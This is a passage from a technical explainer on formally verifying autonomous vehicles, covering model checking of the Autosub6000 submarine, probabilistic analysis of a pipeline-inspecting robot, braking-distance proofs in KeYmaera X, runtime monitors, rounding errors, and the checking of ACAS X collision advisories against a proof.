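Engineers call a fault diagnosable by an agent if, in every run where the fault occurs, the agent eventually knows of it. Ezekiel and colleagues used the same pattern to follow information through the vehicle. They found that whenever the echosounder agent knows of an object ahead, the agent that plans the avoidance eventually knows there is something to avoid, and so in turn do the timer, the retreat counter and two other agents.

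Such results depend on the list of faults. If a fourteenth fault also led to the first termination exception, mission control would no longer know that one of the original five had occurred, because the system could reach a state in which mission control's local state was the same but none of the five had occurred.

### Forty-seven billion states in two hours

MCMAS checked 85 properties in just under 2 hours, using about 203 megabytes of memory. Ezekiel and colleagues print five of the properties, all of which held. The model's variables allow 6.2 × 10²⁷ combinations of values, of which about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ are reachable. MCMAS stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions. It cannot have stored the states one by one, because it used only about one bit of memory for every 29 reachable states.

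This search covered only a model of Autosub6000, whereas the search of the aircraft Executive ran the agent's real code. The team had studied the existing design in detail, consulted the engineers who created it and simulated the model extensively, but model checking still found bugs in the model. These came from minor oversights in the team's analysis of the design. Once the team had fixed them, the compiler could inject the same faults as before into the corrected model without anyone rewriting the properties. The team do not report finding a fault in Autosub6000 itself.

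### What happens to depth and motion

The compiler produces a finite model, but depth, speed and position are continuous. In *Hybrid Automata Dicretising Agents for Formal Modelling of Robots*, Molnar and Veres explain how to replace these continuous values by reducing a hybrid system to a set of true-or-false statements. For example, a depth in metres might become the statement "the vehicle is too deep".

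This makes the search possible but leaves out how fast things happen. Suppose the alarm depth is 50 metres above the greatest depth the hull can withstand, and the vehicle is sinking at 1 metre per second. If the emergency system stops the descent in 40 seconds, the vehicle has 10 metres to spare, but if it takes 60 seconds, the vehicle goes 10 metres too deep. A model with only two depths, "too deep" and "not too deep", cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot show that the vehicle has room for its 180-degree turn when the echosounder first detects an obstacle. The search can establish that the alarm always leads to an abort, but someone has to calculate separately whether the abort comes in time.

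Ezekiel and colleagues recount that an earlier study, by O'Connor and colleagues in 2006, included time but not faults. It modelled an underwater vehicle as a hybrid system and checked safety and liveness properties with UPPAAL. UPPAAL works on timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, so it can check, for example, that an abort follows an alarm within 30 seconds. Quijano, Varshosaz and Wąsowski also use timed automata in *Modeling and Safety Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Behaviors* (2024), but with the more modest aim of building a set of precise specifications that engineers can use to test underwater controllers.

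### Diagnosing faults on the real Autosub6000

A separate project modelled Autosub6000 itself to identify faults from the vehicle's behaviour, not to search every possible run. In *Diagnosis of Autosub 6000 using Automatically Generated Software Models*, Ernits, Dearden and colleagues found that a model of the hardware alone was not enough, because the diagnosis system could not see all the commands that the software sent. They therefore generated a second model from the mission script, the list of instructions for a particular voyage. This was easy to automate because the script has no loops. The combined model can diagnose faults that the hardware model misses.

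*Automated Fault Diagnosis for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2013) reports that a combined model of this kind diagnosed real faults on Autosub6000 that could have led to the loss of the vehicle. An earlier vehicle, Autosub2, had already disappeared under the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. The diagnoses are encouraging evidence that a model of the vehicle's software can match reality closely enough to be useful, but they do not test the separate 27-agent model.

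According to Ernits and colleagues, the mission script often changes completely from one voyage to the next. Any property that depends on the script would have to be model checked again each time.

### Adding probabilities

The Autosub6000 search does not distinguish between a fault that occurs on every voyage and one that occurs on one voyage in a thousand. Probabilistic model checking also covers every reachable state, but it accounts for this difference by giving each transition a probability, and the tool calculates how likely a property is to hold.

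The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Take a submarine that is looking for a pipeline on the seabed. It has three states: searching, pipeline found and thruster failed. From "searching", one step leads to:

- pipeline found, with probability 0.59;
- searching again, with probability 0.40;
- thruster failed, with probability 0.01.

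Let x be the probability that the submarine finds the pipeline before a thruster fails. It can succeed at once, with probability 0.59, or it can still be searching after one step, with probability 0.40, in which case its chances are x again. So

x = 0.59 + 0.40x

which gives x = 0.59 / 0.60, or about 0.983. A deadline is just as easy to include. The probability of finding the pipeline within two steps is 0.59 + 0.40 × 0.59 = 0.826.

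The calculation is exact, but the result is accurate only if the three numbers that go into it are. If the probability of a thruster failure were 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the probability of finding the pipeline were 0.58, x would fall to 0.967 and the risk that a thruster fails first would double from 1.7% to 3.3%.

### A vehicle that inspects pipelines

The three numbers come from a larger model in *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023), by Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues. Their vehicle searches for a pipeline at a low, medium or high altitude above the seabed. At a higher altitude it sees more of the seabed and its thrusters are less likely to catch seaweed, but it cannot see the bottom in cloudy water. After finding the pipeline, the vehicle follows it at low altitude. At each step, if no thruster has failed recently, it inspects another metre with probability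 0.92, loses the pipeline with probability 0.05 and suffers a thruster failure with probability 0.03.

The visibility of the water changes at random, while the vehicle's controller chooses the altitude, so the model assigns no probability to that choice. A model that combines chance with free choices is a Markov decision process, and a model checker calculates the lowest and highest values over every way of making the choices. Päßler and colleagues used ProFeat, which treats the vehicle as a family of four configurations (searching at each of the three altitudes, and following) and checks them all in one run.

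They asked whether the vehicle always finishes, how much time and energy it needs, and how likely it is to suffer a thruster failure. They modelled inspections of 10 metres of pipeline in the North Sea, where the water is cloudy and currents often stir up the seabed, and 30 metres in the Caribbean, where the water is clearer. Each step in the model represents one minute, and energy is in arbitrary units.

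| Result (2023 model) | North Sea | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of finishing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected time, lowest to highest | 23.7 to 32.4 minutes | 55.5 to 1,315.6 minutes |
| Expected energy, lowest to highest | 24.8 to 44.4 | 59.1 to 4,723.3 |
| Lowest probability of no thruster failure | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Päßler and colleagues also found that the vehicle recovers from a thruster failure within five steps with a probability above 0.95. This result adds little to the model's assumptions, because the part of the model they print gives a failed thruster a 0.5 chance of restarting at each step, so the chance that it restarts within five steps is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97.

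The highest figures for the Caribbean, at almost 22 hours to inspect 30 metres of pipe, come from the worst controller that the rules allow, which no reasonable designer would build. The vehicle cannot find the pipeline during a step in which it changes altitude, so a controller can prolong the search by repeatedly switching altitude. It has to stop switching when the water becomes so cloudy that only the low altitude is allowed, and this happens less often in the Caribbean.

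The worst case also depends heavily on details of the model. In October 2025, Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues, in *Feature-Oriented Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System*, published a revised version. They raised the visibility at which the vehicle may leave low altitude, tried a second model of the water and added two intermediate altitudes. The expected energy for the Caribbean changed as follows:

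| Model of the Caribbean mission | Lowest energy | Highest energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 59.1 | 4,723.3 |
| Higher visibility thresholds | 59.1 | 963.9 |
| The same, with water equally likely to clear or to cloud over | 59.1 | 382.2 |
| Higher thresholds and five altitudes, original water model | 58.6 | 3,011.4 |

The lowest figure hardly changes, so it is a reasonably stable estimate of what a good controller could achieve in this model. The highest varies by a factor of twelve. In the North Sea, the second water model instead raised the highest energy from 31.5 to 139.6. An operator choosing a battery size could not rely on any of these upper figures without first measuring how the water behaves.

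Päßler and colleagues had expected a conflict between saving time and saving energy, since climbing improves the view but uses power. In the revised study, they found almost none in the North Sea version with three altitudes, where a single strategy comes within about 0.01 of the best possible value for both.

On a laptop, each calculation of time or energy took at most 3.8 seconds with three altitudes and 15.5 seconds with five. With the strength of the currents left open, finding the value that minimises the energy took less than two seconds for the North Sea but about 25 minutes for the Caribbean, where the longer inspection makes the model larger.

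In the versions described so far, the vehicle always finishes its mission eventually because every failure can be repaired. Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Self-Adaptive Systems as Software Product Lines*, added a sonar and a camera that can fail permanently. If both fail, the vehicle aborts its mission. The lowest probability of finishing fell from 1.0 to 0.962 in the North Sea and to 0.747 in the Caribbean. The earlier versions guaranteed completion only because they left these faults out, much as what is known about Autosub6000's mission control depends on its list of 13 faults. Päßler and colleagues also checked eight properties of the controller, including that it eventually stops using a failed sonar for good, and all eight held.

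These figures rest on probabilities that the team estimated and had not validated by experiment, so they are not predictions about a real submarine. The team aimed to show that the method works, and they say that a realistic analysis would need real data and help from experts. The controller's properties hold in every run or with probability 1, so modest changes to the estimates would normally leave them true.

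### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers increasingly use probabilistic model checking to create a controller instead of checking a finished one. The tool calculates the best value over all possible choices, so it can also return the choices that achieve it. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes this trend in robotics and mentions a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

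Other recent work moves away from exhaustive search. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) examines an underwater maintenance vehicle that could collide with structures on the seabed because of an operator's mistake or a fault in the vehicle. A component called the Last Response Engine monitors the vehicle and enforces safety limits. The engine's model contains real numbers, so the model checker FDR could not check it directly. The researchers instead used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the engine never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state from which it cannot continue. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) takes a National Oceanography Centre vehicle with the same kind of engine and uses language models to generate the system models from human-written requirements.

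Isabelle can handle real numbers without first reducing them to a few categories, which removes one weakness of the Autosub6000 study. But freedom from deadlock doesn't guarantee safety, because an engine that never stops running could still respond too late to prevent a collision.

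## Proofs about braking distance and how they reach the car's computer

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving claims about motion, such as that a car always brakes in time. KeYmaera X is a prover for this logic and was used to verify the car on a line.

### From "after every run" to arithmetic

The logic describes a vehicle as a short program of decisions and motion. If α is such a program and φ is a condition, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. A safety claim has the form

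start conditions → [(control; motion)\*] no collision

where the arrow means "if … then" and the star again marks repetition. A run may end at any instant while the vehicle is moving, so "after every run" covers every moment of a trip and not just its end.

KeYmaera X proves such a formula by taking the program apart. For each kind of instruction, it has a rule that leaves less program to deal with:

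| Part of the program | What "φ after every run" becomes |
|---|---|
| choose any number v | φ is true for every v |
| continue only if Q is true | if Q is true, then φ is true |
| do either α or β | φ is true after every run of α and after every run of β |
| do α, then β | after every run of α, φ is true after every run of β |
| move at velocity v for at most T seconds | φ is true at position p + tv for every t from 0 to T |
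| repeat α any number of times | an invariant is true at the start, every run of α preserves it, and it implies φ |

For the car on a line, with its test p + Tv > 0 and its invariant p > 0, the rules remove the loop, the choice, the test and the motion in turn. For the step that preserves the invariant, this remains:

for all p, v and t: if p > 0, p + Tv > 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T, then p + tv > 0

Once the program has been eliminated, the remaining formula contains only sums, products and comparisons of real numbers. A solver can determine whether any such formula is true, but the time it needs can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

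Finding the invariant is harder to automate. Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that no algorithm can settle every safety claim of this form, so people have to supply some of the ideas. For simple models, people usually need to supply only the invariants. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) report in *VeriPhy* that KeYmaera X then typically completes proofs like theirs automatically.

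A run of the model stops when it fails a test, and the proof does not count it, so a badly written test can exclude collisions from the proof. If a modeller writes that the cars move "only while they are at least 5 metres apart", no run contains a collision, and the prover would accept any controller, even a reckless one. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) warns that subtle modelling errors can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe, and offers guidelines for finding such errors.

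### Deriving the following distance

Prebet and colleagues used the logic to work out how closely an autonomous car may follow another on a highway. The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the autonomous car | 30 m/s |
| w | speed of the lead car | 25 m/s |
| b | braking that the autonomous car can always achieve | 5 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking of the lead car | 8 m/s² |
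| T | longest time between two decisions | 1 s |
| L | minimum spacing | 5 m |

The model treats each car as a point, such as its front bumper, and L is the length of a car, here 5 metres. The clear road between two cars is therefore always 5 metres less than the gap g, and the cars touch when g is 5 metres.

A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b), which here is 900/10 = 90 metres. The worst thing the lead car can do is brake as hard as possible, which brings it to a stop after w²/(2B) = 625/16 = 39.1 metres. Anything gentler leaves it further ahead. If both cars brake now, they end up more than L apart provided that

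g > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + L = 90 − 39.1 + 5 = 55.9 metres

In this example, the autonomous car is faster until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end. More generally, the proof assumes that the lead car's hardest braking is at least as strong as the autonomous car's guaranteed braking. The gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end.

This rule is enough for a car that is already braking. A car that chooses some other acceleration a may have to keep it for T seconds before it can decide again. During that time it covers vT + aT²/2 and its speed becomes v + aT. The braking distance from the new speed is

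(v + aT)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

Adding the distance covered during the delay gives the total the car needs:

v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

The second term is the correction for the delay. Its "1" accounts for the road covered before braking starts, and its a/b for the extra road needed to lose the speed gained in the meantime. The required gap grows by this amount:

| Choice | Correction | Gap must exceed |
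|---|---|---|
| brake at 5 m/s² | 0 × 27.5 = 0 m | 55.9 m |
| coast | 1 × 30 = 30 m | 85.9 m |
| accelerate at 5 m/s² | 2 × 32.5 = 65 m | 120.9 m |

A direct calculation confirms the last figure. After accelerating for one second, the car has covered 32.5 metres and is travelling at 35 m/s. It needs another 35²/10 = 122.5 metres to stop, for a total of 155 metres. Subtracting the lead car's 39.1 metres and adding the 5 metres of spacing gives 120.9 metres. The rule also covers intermediate gaps, so with a gap of 100 metres, for instance, the car may accelerate at up to about 2.1 m/s².

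The formula needs an exception for a slow car that brakes gently. At 2 m/s, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops within the second, after 0.67 metres. The formula gives only 0.60 metres, because it treats the car as if it rolled backwards for the rest of the second. Prebet and colleagues use the car's actual stopping distance in such cases. They also never rely on braking harder than b, even if the car is currently braking harder, since it might not be able to keep that up.

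### What the proof took and what it assumes

The decision rule alone is not an invariant, because the cars keep moving between decisions. Prebet and colleagues obtained an invariant by replacing T with the time left until the next decision. If T is 1 second and the car last decided 0.4 seconds ago, the correction covers the remaining 0.6 seconds. They also proved a corresponding rule for an autonomous car that speeds up to escape a car behind it.

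| Proof in KeYmaera X | Steps | Time | Share spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion preserves the invariant, car ahead | 15,378 | 21.4 s | 50% |
| No collision with a car ahead | 21,068 | 14.7 s | 56% |
| Motion preserves the invariant, car behind | 17,456 | 14.5 s | 68% |
| No collision with a car behind | 25,689 | 16.4 s | 42% |

The total was about three minutes, including four further proofs that connect the rule to a neural-network driver, and 60% of it was spent on arithmetic. These times are for running the finished proof scripts on a computer and exclude the time people spent finding the invariants and writing the scripts.

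The result holds for a trip of any length. It also holds for any values of the limits that meet a few basic conditions, so a manufacturer with different brakes can use its own numbers without a new proof. The car's reaction time and braking power may vary during the drive, as long as they stay within the limits.

The model contains one straight lane and two cars. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, the controller knows the positions and speeds exactly whenever it makes a decision, and the acceleration it chooses takes effect at once. The cars must also start far enough apart for braking to prevent a crash. The proof does not cover a car with one car ahead and another behind, where the two rules could require opposite actions.

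The braking assumption matters most in the example. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 90. A car that had kept only the 55.9-metre gap required for braking would hit the one in front. Engineers can guard against this by choosing a lower value of b. Fulton and Platzer build such an allowance into a similar model by letting an unknown disturbance, up to a stated limit, weaken the brakes. They argue that the allowance must cover every disturbance within the limit, because even an unlikely one may occur during a long drive.

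### An earlier proof for a whole highway

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) used the same expression to correct for delay, but always with the car's maximum acceleration. A car that fails this stricter test has to brake unless it is standing still. With the numbers above and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², it could coast only if the gap exceeded 120.9 metres. The 2025 rule uses the car's chosen acceleration instead, so it allows coasting from 85.9 metres.

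The 2011 proof covers any number of cars and lanes. Loos and colleagues built it up in four stages: two cars, a lane of any number of cars, a lane that cars can enter and leave, and a highway with several lanes. Each car only has to watch the one directly ahead. The proof shows that this also keeps it safely behind every car further ahead, so small delays cannot add up along a line of traffic and cause a crash. This works because every car follows the rule, whereas the 2025 model allows the other car to do anything within its physical limits.

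Lane changes need particular care because two cars might move into the same lane at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, so that the third car is asked to slow down and speed up at the same time. Loos and colleagues prevent this by letting a car enter a lane only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it.

"Safely behind" here means that no collision occurs if both cars brake at once, which corresponds to the 55.9-metre figure. In the model, all cars decide what to do immediately after any lane change, so the car behind can brake without delay. If it coasted for a second before detecting the new car, it would need 85.9 metres. The model reduces this problem by counting a car as present in its new lane from the moment it begins to move over. Loos and colleagues left unsynchronised decisions, inaccurate sensors and curved lanes for later work.

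### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. To set the following distance, the rules assume the same worst case as the 2011 proof: the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed rate, while the lead car brakes at its hardest. With the numbers above, this gives 115.9 metres of clear road, which matches the 2011 rule once a car's length is added.

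They wanted an alternative to proving safety by driving. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) repeats their estimate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take a billion hours of driving data. That is equivalent to 1,000 employees driving day and night for 114 years, and the driving would have to start again after any change to the software.

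The rules offer a different guarantee from the two proofs. A car that obeys them may still be in an accident, but it will never be to blame for one. This is a realistic aim, since no car can prevent every other driver from hitting it. But it also requires showing that every accident has at least one party to blame. Otherwise, rules that forbade nothing would pass, because nobody could break them.

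Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their results by hand and gave some of the proofs only in outline. When Roohi and colleagues wrote out the rules for a straight road precisely, they found a couple of problems and inconsistencies. They posed five verification problems about the rules and examined nine automatic tools, none of which could express the problems. Loos and colleagues had proved a closely related rule seven years earlier, but they used a prover that people guide by hand.

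### Turning a proof into a monitor

A proof about a permitted range of accelerations does not show that the car's software stays within that range. The software may be long and complicated, or a neural network. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore uses the proof to derive a monitor, a test that the car runs every time its software makes a decision.

The monitor compares the values before and after a decision and checks whether the verified control program could have made the same change. In the logic, the formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run of α. ModelPlex starts from the formula "some run of the control program leads from the old values to the new ones". It removes the program with rules like those in the table above, but with "some" in place of "every". The result is a formula of arithmetic, along with a proof that the formula is correct. For the car on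 a line, it has three parts:

- the decision has not changed the position;
- the new velocity satisfies p + Tv > 0;
- the clock is back at 0.

On the highway, the monitor would calculate the gap required for the chosen action. If the gap were 100 metres, it would accept braking or coasting and reject an acceleration of 5 m/s². When the monitor rejects an action, the car switches to a simple fallback, in this case braking, which the proof also covers. The car therefore takes only actions that the verified program could have taken, so the theorem applies even though nobody has examined the software that proposes them.

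A second monitor checks whether the world behaves like the model. It has to allow for small differences, because sensor readings always deviate a little. Bohrer and colleagues illustrate this with a small robot approaching an obstacle at distance d. The robot may drive at a speed v, up to its top speed V, only if d ≥ TV, where T is the length of the control interval. Otherwise it stops. The model predicts a distance of exactly d − vt after t seconds, but the proof only requires enough room for the rest of the interval, so the monitor checks that the distance is at least v(T − t).

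When this second monitor raises an alarm, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the lead car on the highway brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allows at most 8. It stops after 31.3 metres instead of 39.1, and by the time the monitor detects the harder braking, the car behind may already have lost some of that 7.8 metres of room. The fallback may still prevent a crash, but Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if there is a known limit on how far reality departs from the model.

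### A rounding error of ten centimetres

ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, but *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a processor can hardly calculate with infinite precision in a reasonable time, if at all. The car's computer therefore rounds, which can make it permit an action that the exact formula forbids.

Suppose the car takes its position from a map grid that counts metres from the equator, and stores it in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Near 4,000,000 metres, neighbouring values in this format are 0.25 metres apart. The autonomous car is at 4,000,000 metres and the lead car is at 4,000,085.9. The true gap of 85.9 metres is too small for coasting, which requires more than 85.9375 metres. But the computer stores the lead car's position as 4,000,086, calculates a gap of 86 metres and lets the car coast. If the lead car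 now brakes as hard as it can, the autonomous car will be about 4 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop, and will hit the lead car.

An extra half-metre of distance would absorb this error, but someone has to work out how large the margin must be, and errors can accumulate. In 1991, after a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia had run for about 100 hours, rounding in its time calculation had built up an error of a third of a second. The battery failed to intercept a missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Recent work on verified control software, such as *HELIX* (2026), still cites the US government's report on the failure.

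### VeriPhy: ranges instead of rounded numbers

Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy, which turns a verified model into a program for the vehicle's processor and proves that the monitor's guarantee still holds after the translation. The program stores each quantity as a range between two 32-bit whole numbers, and when it calculates, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up so that the range always contains the exact value.

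A comparison between two ranges can be true, false or unknown. In the highway example, the lead car's position would become a range from 4,000,085.75 to 4,000,086 metres. The gap is then between 85.75 and 86 metres, so whether it exceeds 85.9375 metres is unknown. VeriPhy treats "unknown" like "false" and uses the fallback, so the car brakes. Rounding can therefore make the car brake unnecessarily, but it cannot make the monitor accept a dangerous choice.

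This format also limits whole numbers to about 2.1 billion. The robot in the trial measured distances in micrometres and never needed a number above 750,000. A highway car that stored its speed in millimetres per second would exceed the limit when squaring 50 m/s. VeriPhy replaces results that are too large with infinity, which keeps the comparison sound, but an engineer would have to choose coarser units to make the car usable.

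Several steps still rely on unproved assumptions. VeriPhy rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs with a second, verified program, but this program accepts the arithmetic solver's answers without checking them. The recheck took 6.5 seconds for the robot. In the highway proofs, such arithmetic took more than half the computing time. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the unverified software cannot overwrite the monitor's memory and that the user-written sensor drivers give correct readings.

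The team tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second, starting 75 centimetres from an obstacle. With up to 0.22 seconds between decisions, the rule d ≥ TV gives a threshold of 5.5 centimetres. They ran the robot with a correct controller and with a deliberately faulty one that sped up close to the obstacle. The monitor caught the fault, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short of the obstacle. The verified program treated the sensor readings as exact, but the distance sensor could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres. The team handled this error outside the proof, by adding a safety margin of about 3 centimetres.

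This is good evidence that the method can run on cheap hardware, but a test at less than one kilometre per hour is undemanding. Later work by some of the same researchers, listed on the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, extends the approach to ground robots that follow waypoints. The highway rule has not gone through the whole process. Prebet and colleagues used VeriPhy's approach in their simulations but wrote the monitor in Python, without the verified translation.

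### NASA's geofencing code

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. To enforce it, the software must decide whether a point lies inside a polygon. NASA's *PolyCARP* is an open-source package for such calculations. It includes formal models of its algorithms, written for the theorem prover PVS.

The developers first linked the algorithms to the code by testing. In *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe how they proved the algorithms correct, ran them on generated test cases and compared the outputs with those of the code. NASA used the same process for ICAROUS. Such testing can reveal many programming mistakes, but it can miss a rounding error that affects only some inputs.

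In 2019, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*. Their algorithm follows the fence edge by edge and counts how many times the fence winds around the drone. If rounding reverses the result of a test, the program takes the wrong branch and the count can change, so the answer may be wrong even for a drone far from the fence.

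Their remedy starts from a calculated bound on the rounding error. Suppose the exact algorithm tests whether some quantity is positive, and rounding can change that quantity by at most e. The new code returns "yes" only if the computed value is above e and "no" only if it is below −e. Otherwise, it returns a warning. As in VeriPhy, the program can finish without a definite answer, but here the rest of the system has to determine what to do next. A ground robot can stop when it gets a warning, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its designers need another safe response.

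Rounding also affects the positions that aircraft broadcast to each other. Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, examined the code that packs an aircraft's position into its radio broadcasts and unpacks it again. The algorithm repeatedly rounds numbers down to a whole number, which can turn a tiny error into a large one. If a result should be 5 but comes out as 4.9999999, it becomes 4. Titolo and colleagues rearranged the formulas to reduce the rounding error, then proved that the new version is mathematically equivalent to the standard and that its floating-point code works correctly.

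## Aircraft collision warnings compared with a proof

The researchers who proved the highway rule had also designed it, so they could choose a rule simple enough to prove. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, to succeed TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an imminent mid-air collision. The engineers computed ACAS X's advice by optimisation, with operational needs in mind. Other researchers then worked out separately when each piece of advice is safe, proved the result and compared it with the advice ACAS X would give.

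### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The versions that researchers compared with the proof had 16 such advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not act. The aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision (a near miss, for short), in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft carrying ACAS X. These distances define a flat disc around the aircraft carrying ACAS X, and the intruder must stay outside it.

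The optimisation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, like the model of the pipeline submarine. The system chooses the advisory, and chance determines how the aircraft move. A near miss has a very large penalty, and an alert has a small one because it disturbs the pilot. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the calculation in an early published version. It works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, in one-second steps over 40 seconds. At each step, the expected penalty of an advisory is its own penalty plus the average penalty of the situations it may lead to, assuming the best choices from then on.

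The result is a compromise between preventing near misses and limiting alerts. Suppose a near miss carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If an alert cuts the chance of a near miss from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty falls from 5 to 2, so the alert is worthwhile. If it cuts the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.1, so the best choice is not to alert, even though an alert would be safer.

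The computer stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X finds the points in the table closest to the current situation, interpolates between them and picks the advisory with the best score, after adjusting for matters such as the ground below. The version called run 13 has 648,591,384,375 points. Each is a combination of seven quantities:

| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to the aircraft | 45 |
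| Vertical speed of the aircraft | 25 |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | 25 |
| Previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of the relative motion | 37 |

ACAS X builds these combinations from two smaller tables that together contain fewer than 39 million points. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the table using less memory.

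### Where the advice to climb is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table indirectly, because following every possible future from every point would take far too long. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near miss. They proved the regions correct for a hybrid system of two aircraft, then tested whether each point of the table lies in the region for the advisory that ACAS X gives there.

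For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The slowest permitted response gives the lowest path, and any other keeps the aircraft on or above it. An intruder is therefore safe if it always stays below the discs around each point on this path, or to one side of them.

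For an intruder approaching head-on, the following formula describes part of the region:

h < u(r − 500)/s − (u − v)²/(2a) − 100

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | height of the intruder above the aircraft | to be found |
| r | horizontal distance | 10,500 ft |
| s | closing speed | 500 ft/s |
| v | climb rate at the start | 0 ft/s |
| u | climb rate the advisory requires | 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min) |
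| a | least upward acceleration | 8 ft/s² |

In the example, the intruder flies level and comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10,000/500 = 20 seconds. A steady climb at 25 feet per second would gain 500 feet in that time, but the aircraft gains about 39 feet less because it must first accelerate to that rate. It therefore climbs at least 461 feet before the intruder arrives, and the advisory is safe if the intruder started less than 361 feet above it. The formula applies when the aircraft reaches the required climb rate before the intruder is within 500 feet. Jeannin and colleagues derived similar formulas for closer intruders.

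The design work for ACAS X assumes that pilots take up to 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and up to 3 seconds to respond to a strengthened one. During the delay, the model lets the aircraft accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a stated limit. With a delay of 3 seconds and a limit of a third of gravitational acceleration, the aircraft in the example could be 48 feet lower and sinking at 32 feet per second when the pilot responds. This lowers the limit on the intruder's height from 361 feet to 74 feet.

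The calculation changes only slightly for encounters that are not head-on. If both aircraft hold a straight course and the intruder would pass 300 feet to one side, its path crosses the disc along a shorter line. The calculation then uses 400 feet instead of 500, because 300² + 400² = 500². If the intruder would pass more than 500 feet to one side, no near miss can occur.

### The proof

The theorem is in differential dynamic logic and has the same form as the one for the highway:

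start in the safe region of an advisory → [(advice; pilot's response; motion)\*] no near miss

At each repetition, the system may keep its current advisory or switch to any other whose region contains the current situation. The pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The theorem therefore covers every way of following the advice, including a much steeper climb than requested.

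Jeannin and colleagues wrote each region in two ways. The first has the form "at every moment t, the intruder is outside the disc", which is easier to prove but too slow to evaluate billions of times. The second uses formulas like the one above, which contain no t and are quick to compute. A solver could in principle derive the second version from the first, but not in a reasonable time, so the group constructed it by hand and proved that the two are equivalent.

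### Hundreds of billions of points

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* first tested 4,461,600 points from run 12, an earlier version of the table. All were head-on encounters in which ACAS X had not yet given any advice and the pilot reacted at once. The advice failed the test at 44,306 points, or 1.0%. The intruder was too close for any advisory to help at 11,524 of these, but a different advisory would have been safe at the other 32,782.

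The 2015 overview extended the comparison to all 648.6 billion points of run 13, with a 3-second delay. It reports that 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable" and 2.3%, about 15.2 billion, were counterexamples. A point is unresolvable if no advisory meets the proved condition there, so the 97.7% includes points where the advice was not shown to be safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, count the unresolvable points separately. They limited this test to the roughly 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". With the same delay and acceleration limit as before, the results were:

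| Result | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice safe | about 169 billion | 86.5% |
| Counterexample (another advisory would be safe) | 14.95 billion | 7.6% |
| Unresolvable | 11.59 billion | 5.9% |

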